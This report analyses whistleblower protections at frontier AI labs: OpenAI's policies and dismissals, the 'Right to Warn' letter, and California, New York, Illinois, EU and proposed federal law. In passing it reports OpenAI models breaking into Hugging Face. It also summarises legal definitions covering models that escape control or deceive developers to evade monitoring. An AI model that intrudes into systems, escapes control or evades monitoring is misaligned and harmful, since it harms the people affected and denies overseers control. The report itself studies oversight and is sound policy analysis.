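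After the terms became public that May, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the ban on criticism. Anthropic later committed in its scaling policy not to use such clauses to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns.

In June 2024 current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted. They made four requests, as described by The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* and Whistleblower Network News. OpenAI has met some of them more fully than others:

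| What the signatories asked of companies | OpenAI's position in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Do not ban criticism about risks | It had dropped the ban for most former staff, but confidentiality agreements still forbid revealing trade secrets |
| Create a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board and regulators | It has an anonymous line, but Compliance decides whether a safety concern reaches the board; staff can contact regulators directly |
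| Support a culture of open criticism | It says that it expects, values and protects internal disagreement |
| Do not punish people who go public after internal routes fail | It protects reports to government bodies; it mentions protection for going public only where EU law provides it |

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee who goes public may reveal secrets that competitors or attackers could use. But it also makes the other requests more effective, because managers have more reason to deal with a warning internally if they know it may become public when ignored.

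OpenAI replied that it already held question-and-answer sessions with the board, offered office hours with leaders and had an anonymous hotline, The Financial Gazette reported. It agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). OpenAI (2026) dates the hotline to April 2024 on a page introducing its current policy, so the hotline was not a concession to the letter's signatories.

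Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company earlier that year, told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what the company thought appropriate to publish. An anonymous hotline would do little about this, because staff can discourage a paper without breaking any rule.

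That summer, ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, alleging that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from speaking to regulators. On 1 August, the US senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was concerned the agreements might be "stifling" such disclosures (Grassley (2024)).

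In October 2024, OpenAI published a version of its Raising Concerns Policy that opens with staff's responsibility to report misconduct (OpenAI, 2024). The 2026 version covers AI safety concerns alongside misconduct and sets out a procedure for raising them, though this procedure is weaker than the one for misconduct.

### What is known about the other labs

Much less public information is available about internal channels at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. AIWI stated on its publication campaign page that OpenAI was the only AI company to have published its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has since released its whistleblowing policy on its own scaling rules. Drew suggested in *The Information* (*OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*) that the two companies' updates could pressure others to follow.

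An unpublished internal procedure can be good, but outsiders can't check whether it covers safety objections or only fraud and harassment, and job candidates can't compare it with a rival company's.

An employee who is dissatisfied after complaining internally may go to a regulator. Longterm Wiki recounts that Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, told the US Federal Trade Commission that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, was producing images of sexualised violence and other harmful pictures. He alleged that Microsoft's lawyers had blocked his attempts to alert the public. This is one employee's allegation, reported second-hand, and it concerns a product that was already available.

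Evidence about whether employees trust these channels is also limited. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' policies. This is plausible, but AIWI is campaigning for change, and so general a claim can't show whether trust differs between labs.

AIWI's discussion of OpenAI's policy cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. AIWI takes this as a sign that reporting internally may increase an employee's risk.

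The figure can't establish that by itself, because most people who raise a concern probably raise it internally first. Suppose that 950 employees report to their company and 50 go to a regulator, and that employers retaliate against 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. Internal reporters then make up 90% of the retaliation cases, but each faces a risk of about 9.5%, compared with 20% for those who went to the regulator. The research does show that an internal channel isn't safe just because the company set it up.

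### What discourages people from objecting

An employee who uses one of these channels has to trust the company to keep its own promises. AIWI points out that internal policies don't create legally enforceable rights unless they explicitly say so and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. US technology companies normally employ people "at will", so they can dismiss someone without giving a reason as long as they don't break a specific law.

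Another deterrent is the risk that raising a concern will be treated as leaking. The OpenAI document that protects people who speak up also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. This is reasonable for a company whose secrets could help an attacker or a rival. But safety staff often need to share detailed evidence to persuade anyone, and they could lose their jobs over a small mistake about who may see it.

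Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control very advanced AI. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said he wrote a memo warning that the company needed better protection against foreign espionage, shared it with the board after a major security incident, and got an official warning from HR for doing so. OpenAI later fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, The Decoder reported in 2024.

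The account of the HR warning comes from Aschenbrenner himself, and the warning does not prove that OpenAI invented the leak allegation. But a colleague who heard only that Aschenbrenner had sent a security memo to the board, had been warned and had later lost his job would probably hesitate to send the board a similar memo.

Employees can lower the risk by objecting together. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, more than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signers. A company can hardly fire that many people. However, a petition suits a general demand and is of little use to a tester who has one bad result a few days before a launch.

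### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI's handling of the matter gave its employees new reasons to worry about what they were permitted to do. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's first explanation, which was that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

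All three worked on subjects related to the company's recent safety problems. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni also worked on that investigation and was trying to get AI companies to agree to preserve "monitorability", the ability to catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

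A week later they published their letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisory groups, along with individual statements. Their accounts, as told in the letter and by NPR, differ from one another in important ways:

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still developing |
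| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked company secrets | He shared no company secrets, consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from documents |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and asked IT to remove it; when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes |

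Korbak said that OpenAI gave him the reason orally, without saying what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. According to Forlini, Korbak said the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

The three also denied being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that might be harder to monitor. They argued that they had no motive, because the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but wrote that OpenAI had never raised this with them.

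OpenAI responded on 9 October that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It denied that the decisions were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas.

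The company gave reporters slightly more detail. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with a number of clear violations, and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. It told NPR that each dismissed employee had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The NPR statement seems to allow that some of the alleged violations did involve that work, which would fit what Korbak says he was told.

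ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI still had not explained exactly why it fired the three researchers. The company has not said publicly which rules each researcher broke, what information was involved or who received it. The researchers' central complaint is that OpenAI had previously treated similar behaviour as acceptable, but it is unclear whether it had.

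The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. Wang accepts that she opened a sensitive email, and the other two researchers accept that they were in close contact with outsiders. The sides disagree about whether the researchers had permission and why OpenAI reacted as it did. The researchers may have broken a written rule while believing they were following normal practice, or OpenAI may have enforced a real rule against people it found inconvenient while ignoring it for others. The public evidence does not show which happened, and the answer could differ for each researcher.

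The dismissals are limited evidence of how OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy works, because the three did not write that they had filed a report under it and their dispute was not about whether to release a particular model. METR is also a private nonprofit, and OpenAI's promise that staff can freely contact outside bodies covers only government ones. An employee who works with an outside evaluator therefore depends mainly on her managers' permission. If that permission is informal, she may struggle to prove later that she had it.

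### The feared chilling effect

Korbak et al. wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. They argued that if people could now be dismissed for conduct that had been acceptable a month earlier, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed.

This could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. Employees respond to what they think happened, and the company had told them little to help them tell a serious leak from an awkward conversation with METR. But the researchers described the mood inside the company after they had left, and they had an interest in how people saw their case. Nobody has published figures showing whether employees raised fewer concerns afterwards.

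The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors a permanent place in the company, to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and to publicly reaffirm that staff could raise concerns inside and outside the company. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. An unnamed research leader at OpenAI wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. OpenAI gave the memo to NPR.

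One of their fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far, and METR was among the assessors OpenAI began admitting in November. OpenAI's published arrangements for those assessors include protocols for talking to employees, which may give the next person in Korbak's job a clearer idea of what is allowed.

On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep its model pause in place until there was independent oversight. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, saw a wider problem in the affair: AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This puts an employee who knows more than the company has disclosed in a difficult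 position, because even a truthful correction may reveal confidential information.

### An executive who opposed adult content

OpenAI had earlier fired a top safety executive after she opposed its plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by KFGO, an American radio station, in February 2026. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

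The order of events can't settle this dispute, because an executive who objects to a product may also have mistreated a colleague, and a company may use a complaint as a pretext for removing someone who objects. To find out why the company dismissed her, an investigator would need to see the complaint, learn whether the people who dismissed her knew of her objection when they made the decision, and compare her treatment with that of others accused of similar conduct.

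At OpenAI, staff in departments such as Compliance and Employee Relations normally examine claims of retaliation. They ultimately answer to the same chief executive as the managers whose decisions they review. OpenAI says it checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a case, but a dismissed executive who doubts that this check is enough has to take the claim outside the company.

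## Legal protection for employees who report outside the company

An employee at an American AI lab who warns the authorities depends mainly on state law for protection, because Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for the AI industry. California has whistleblower rules for frontier AI companies, and similar rules take effect in Illinois in January 2027. New York's final AI law has no such rules. All three states also have older whistleblower laws that apply to every industry, and for some AI employees the older law gives better protection.

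The differences matter a lot to someone like the tester who found that a model refused only 60 of 100 harmful requests in one language. Suppose those requests were about biological weapons, and the executive saw the figure and still launched the model. The lab followed its safety framework and described the results accurately in its system card, so it broke no law or company policy. The tester still thinks the safeguards are inadequate and wants to tell someone outside the company.

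### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, the whistleblower provisions of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) have protected "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries caused by a model that has escaped control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A tester who checks whether a model helps with biological weapons should qualify, but a product engineer who happens to see her results probably would not.

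To be protected, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53's rules for developers or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The tester must rely on the second ground because the lab has broken no rule.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly. It must be foreseeable and material, and the model must materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

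- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The 40 requests the model failed to refuse are therefore not enough by themselves. The tester needs reason to think that the answers gave expert-level help, so one detailed and accurate answer would support her case better than 40 vague ones. She also needs reason to think that people could not find much the same information elsewhere, because SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public.

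Many reasonable warnings would not meet this definition. Robbie Miller's e-mail about Uber's test cars would fail a similar test, because one car was never likely to injure 50 people at once. The warning from testers that OpenAI's GPT-4o update felt slightly off would fail too, because even if a sycophantic model harmed thousands of users, it would do so in separate conversations.

If the tester does meet the legal standard, she can report to California's Attorney General or a federal authority. Inside the company, she can report to anyone with authority over her, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. SB 53 does not list journalists or outside evaluators as recipients, so it would not protect conversations with METR like those that Tomek Korbak says led OpenAI to dismiss him. It also omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies'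 own reports of safety incidents.

The Attorney General can pass an employee's report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a release.

An objecting employee would be in a stronger position if the lab had broken its own framework. SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to comply with the frameworks they publish under it, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A precise commitment gives employees something to report if the company ignores it. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires staff to write down why a remaining risk is acceptable, so a missing justification could violate the law.

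### The anonymous channel that California requires

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The standard for these reports is lower, requiring only a good-faith belief that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation. The company must update the employee who reported every month on its investigation and actions. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report.

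OpenAI's published policy doesn't guarantee monthly updates or a report to directors for AI safety concerns. Even under SB 53, a lab could launch a model that an employee has raised concerns about, and begin work on the next one, before the quarterly report to directors is due.

Companies must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing once a year. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) counts this requirement among the law's strengths, along with its protection for internal reports.

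Employees outside the definition must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects an employee who reasonably believes she is disclosing a violation of a statute or regulation (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Labor Code*, 2026). CSUDH's workplace notice, *Whistleblower Protection Act*, also lists unsafe working conditions, but these concern employee safety. The product engineer who saw the tester's results could report a false system card under this law, but not an accurate one that describes a dangerous model.

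### New York and Illinois

New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, once included whistleblower protections. According to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, they covered employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's attorney general. Cooley writes that an amendment signed on 27 March 2026 removed them, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) places the removal in an earlier amendment. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains no whistleblower provision and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

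The same negotiations also removed the original act's rule prohibiting large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that rule, the tester could have argued that the release itself was illegal. The final act mostly requires developers to publish and report information, so a lab can lawfully release a poorly protected model if it is honest about the protections.

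New York's general whistleblower law protects employees fairly well. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* covers any employee who reasonably believes that an employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The employee does not have to work on catastrophic risk, and there is no minimum number of victims. Employees can report the danger to a regulator, a prosecutor, Congress or a state legislature. The law also protects those who object to the activity or refuse to take part in it, and it applies even if reporting dangers is part of their job.

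Before the tester goes to a public body, she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes the supervisor already knows and will not act. She has already lost the argument internally, so this requirement should not stop her.

Illinois kept its AI whistleblower provisions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, largely copies California's definition of a covered employee, its test for which dangers employees can report, and its process for reporting anonymously within the company. It also lets employees report to the state's emergency management agency. The act does not require developers to publish and follow a safety framework until January 2028, so during 2027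 an employee cannot report a developer's failure to follow its framework as a violation of the act.

Illinois's older law, the *Whistleblower Act*, is again broader. An employee needs only a good-faith belief that a practice poses a substantial and specific danger, and she can report it to any government agency, her supervisor or a board member. The act also covers some reports to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with her employer. That organisation might be an outside evaluator, though the clause seems to require the evaluator's supervisor to make the employer aware of the report.

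A tester in New York or Illinois could get protection for a warning about a danger too small for California's AI law to cover. California law gives a tester there an advantage in court if the lab dismisses her.

### Europe

In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). This protection applies from 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025), but some member states may implement it late (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

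The European Commission's AI Office had opened a reporting channel about eight months earlier. Its users must have a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models or of certain other AI systems. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among them. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which people can anonymously send documents, follow their report's progress and answer questions. Other people can use a separate complaints channel, but they must identify themselves (European Commission, *AI Act Complaints Tool*).

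The directive protects people who have reasonable grounds to believe that they are reporting a breach of EU law, and a danger alone is not enough. This test looks stricter than New York's, but the tester may still meet it, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A claim that the safeguards are inadequate may therefore be a claim that the provider has broken the law. The directive also treats conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules as a breach, even if it is technically lawful. If the tester knows that the lab has done everything the AI Act requires, she has little basis for claiming protection.

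Unlike the American laws discussed here, the directive sometimes protects people who go public. It protects them if they have reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. A tester in San Francisco may be able to use the AI Office's channel, but European law might not protect her job in California.

### The federal bill

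The main U.S. federal proposal, the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would cover the tester's situation directly. Introduced in May 2025 by Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties, it defines an "AI violation" to include a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. If the executive knew about the gap and launched without fixing it, the tester could argue that the launch was such a failure. Under the bill, she could report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, or someone at the company with power to act.

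The bill would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about espionage at OpenAI dealt with such weaknesses. The state AI laws would cover such a report only if the weakness created a catastrophic risk or violated the law.

In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still listed the bill as in committee, with no action since its introduction. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce a new one.

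### If the lab dismisses the tester

Employers rarely admit they are punishing someone for a report. Suppose the lab dismisses the tester two weeks after she contacts the authorities, and says it did so because she copied a confidential document to the wrong folder. She did copy the document, so the case depends on why the lab dismissed her.

Under SB 53, she must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor in her dismissal. The lab then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her for the document anyway. It could do this by showing that it had dismissed other people who made the same mistake but had not reported anything. If it had only warned them, it would probably lose. The same kind of evidence would help settle the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals.

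California based this rule on an established model. A federal law known as AIR21 has given airline workers similar protection since 2000, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act adopts its procedures and burdens of proof. The table compares what a dismissed employee would face under each law.

| Law | Deadline | Who must prove what | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airline law | 90 days to complain to the Labor Department | Employee: the report contributed. Employer: clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | Reinstatement, back pay, compensation and legal costs |
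| California SB 53 | None in the whistleblower section | Same as the airline law | Court orders and attorney's fees, plus remedies under other state laws |
| New York's general law | Two years to sue | Employer can defend itself by showing other grounds | Reinstatement or future pay, lost wages, legal costs, sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois's general law | None in the act | Employer can defend itself by showing that it acted solely on other grounds | Reinstatement, back pay, up to $10,000 in damages and a $10,000 penalty paid to the employee |
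| EU directive | Set by national law | Once the employee shows that she reported and suffered harm, the employer must justify its action | Mostly set by national law |
| Proposed federal AI act | Apparently 90 days to complain, as for airlines | Same as the airline law | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation and legal costs |

Under the federal AI bill, an employee can sue only after filing a complaint with the Labor Department and waiting 180 days without a final decision. The airline law's deadline for that complaint is 90 days, so an employee who spends four months looking for a lawyer could lose her case. The bill's longer deadlines apply only to the lawsuit itself: six years, or three years from when she learned the important facts, with an outer limit of ten years. The equivalent law for nuclear workers allows 180 days to file the complaint.

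Speed also matters after the tester has filed, because in a dispute over a model that is close to launch, a temporary order within weeks may be worth more to her than compensation years later. Under the airline law, the Labor Department can order a company to take a worker back while the company contests the finding. In California, the tester can ask a court for a temporary order as soon as she can show reasonable cause to believe that the lab retaliated. The judge must consider whether her dismissal would deter other covered employees from reporting, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

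The whistleblower section of California's SB 53 does not itself provide for back pay or damages, so an employee would have to claim them under other state laws. Illinois's AI act amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to cover good-faith reports that someone has violated the AI act. Employees can sue under the Whistleblower Act, but the AI act itself creates no right for individuals to sue.

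The airline law protects reports of suspected violations of aviation safety rules, so an airline worker who thinks a lawful practice is dangerous may face the same difficulty as the tester. But aviation has detailed rules on maintenance, equipment and crew, so a worker who sees a serious danger can often find a rule the airline has broken, and the Federal Aviation Administration can ground the aircraft. AI law has few such rules, so protecting reports of lawful dangers is more important.

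### If the tester is a contractor

Labs use many outside workers to test and rate their models. Contractors were well placed, for example, to notice that Anthropic's safeguards were not running on their platforms. If one of these workers reports a concern, the lab could cancel her contract.

California's SB 53 would probably not help a contractor, because it protects only employees. She might argue that the lab should have classified her as an employee, but she would have to win that argument before a court considered her warning. The AI provisions in Illinois have the same limit.

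New York's general law covers independent contractors who are individuals with no employees of their own. Illinois's general law treats a worker as an employee unless she is free from the company's control, does work that is outside its usual business or away from all its premises, and has an independently established trade or business. A freelance tester who follows the lab's instructions on its core product would have a good chance of qualifying as an employee. The European directive covers contractors, and the federal bill would cover current and former ones.

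An employee's protection is less certain if she works for a testing firm that the lab has hired. The general whistleblower laws in New York and Illinois protect reports about the practices of "the employer", but her employer is the testing firm, and the dangerous release is the lab's. The federal bill is broader because it would also cover reports of AI violations by other companies. It would forbid her firm from punishing her, but the lab might still stop hiring the firm.

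### Secrets, security and mistaken reports

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations would oppose it unless lawmakers amended it. Anthropic supported it. These were positions on the whole bill, and according to the analysis, some groups might not have had time to respond to recent amendments.

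The most obvious objection to whistleblower protection is that a report may reveal trade secrets. A tester may have to describe how a safeguard works to explain why it fails. SB 53 limits this risk by protecting only reports to officials and to certain people inside the company. It also exempts employees' reports from public records requests, and state officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security before passing them on. Illinois meant to do the same, but its exemption refers to reports made under Section 30 of the act, while the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. Lawmakers should correct the reference before it leads to a court dispute.

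Secrecy rules can also hide dangers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, which AI companies allegedly use, discourage current and former employees from making disclosures. SB 53 forbids developers from using contracts to block protected reports by covered employees. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for confidentially disclosing trade secrets to officials or lawyers, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The tester's lab has broken no law, so the immunity may not cover her.

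Security is a more serious concern than trade secrets. A list of prompts that make a model help with biological weapons would be dangerous if it leaked, and a state office may protect it less well than the lab does. This is a good reason for officials to set up secure channels, as the AI Office has done, and for an employee to describe the problem first and hand over the prompts only if asked, but it does not justify keeping regulators uninformed. The laws also leave some uncertainty about how an employee may gather evidence. The federal bill protects "any lawful act" of providing information, so an employee who broke the law to get the documents could lose its protection.

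She may also be wrong. The prompts might produce alarming answers that would not work in a laboratory, and an official without expertise might not realise this. But if the law protected only accurate warnings, she would have to prove the danger before reporting it, which Thiokol's engineers could not have done the night before Challenger's launch. Requiring a reasonable belief screens out careless claims without demanding certainty. A mistaken report also does fairly little harm, since officials and the company lose some time but the report cannot by itself stop a release.

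New York law also protects employers in two ways. An employee must tell a supervisor before reporting outside the company, which gives the company a chance to clear up a misunderstanding, and a court can order her to pay the company's legal costs if her lawsuit had no basis in law or fact. The costs rule discourages baseless lawsuits, but it could also frighten an employee with a reasonable case, because a lab can afford far more expensive lawyers than she can.

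### Use so far

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and courts have had little time to decide what counts as a "specific and substantial danger" from an AI model. From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised totals of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. These totals will leave out warnings that employees raised only inside their companies or took to federal authorities. New York and Illinois will also publish annual reports, but the required figures cover safety incidents, not employees' warnings.

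A low number of reports in California could mean that labs are dealing with concerns internally, that employees are afraid to report them, or that few concerns meet the definition of a catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could make the figures more useful by also counting people who asked for help but did not qualify.
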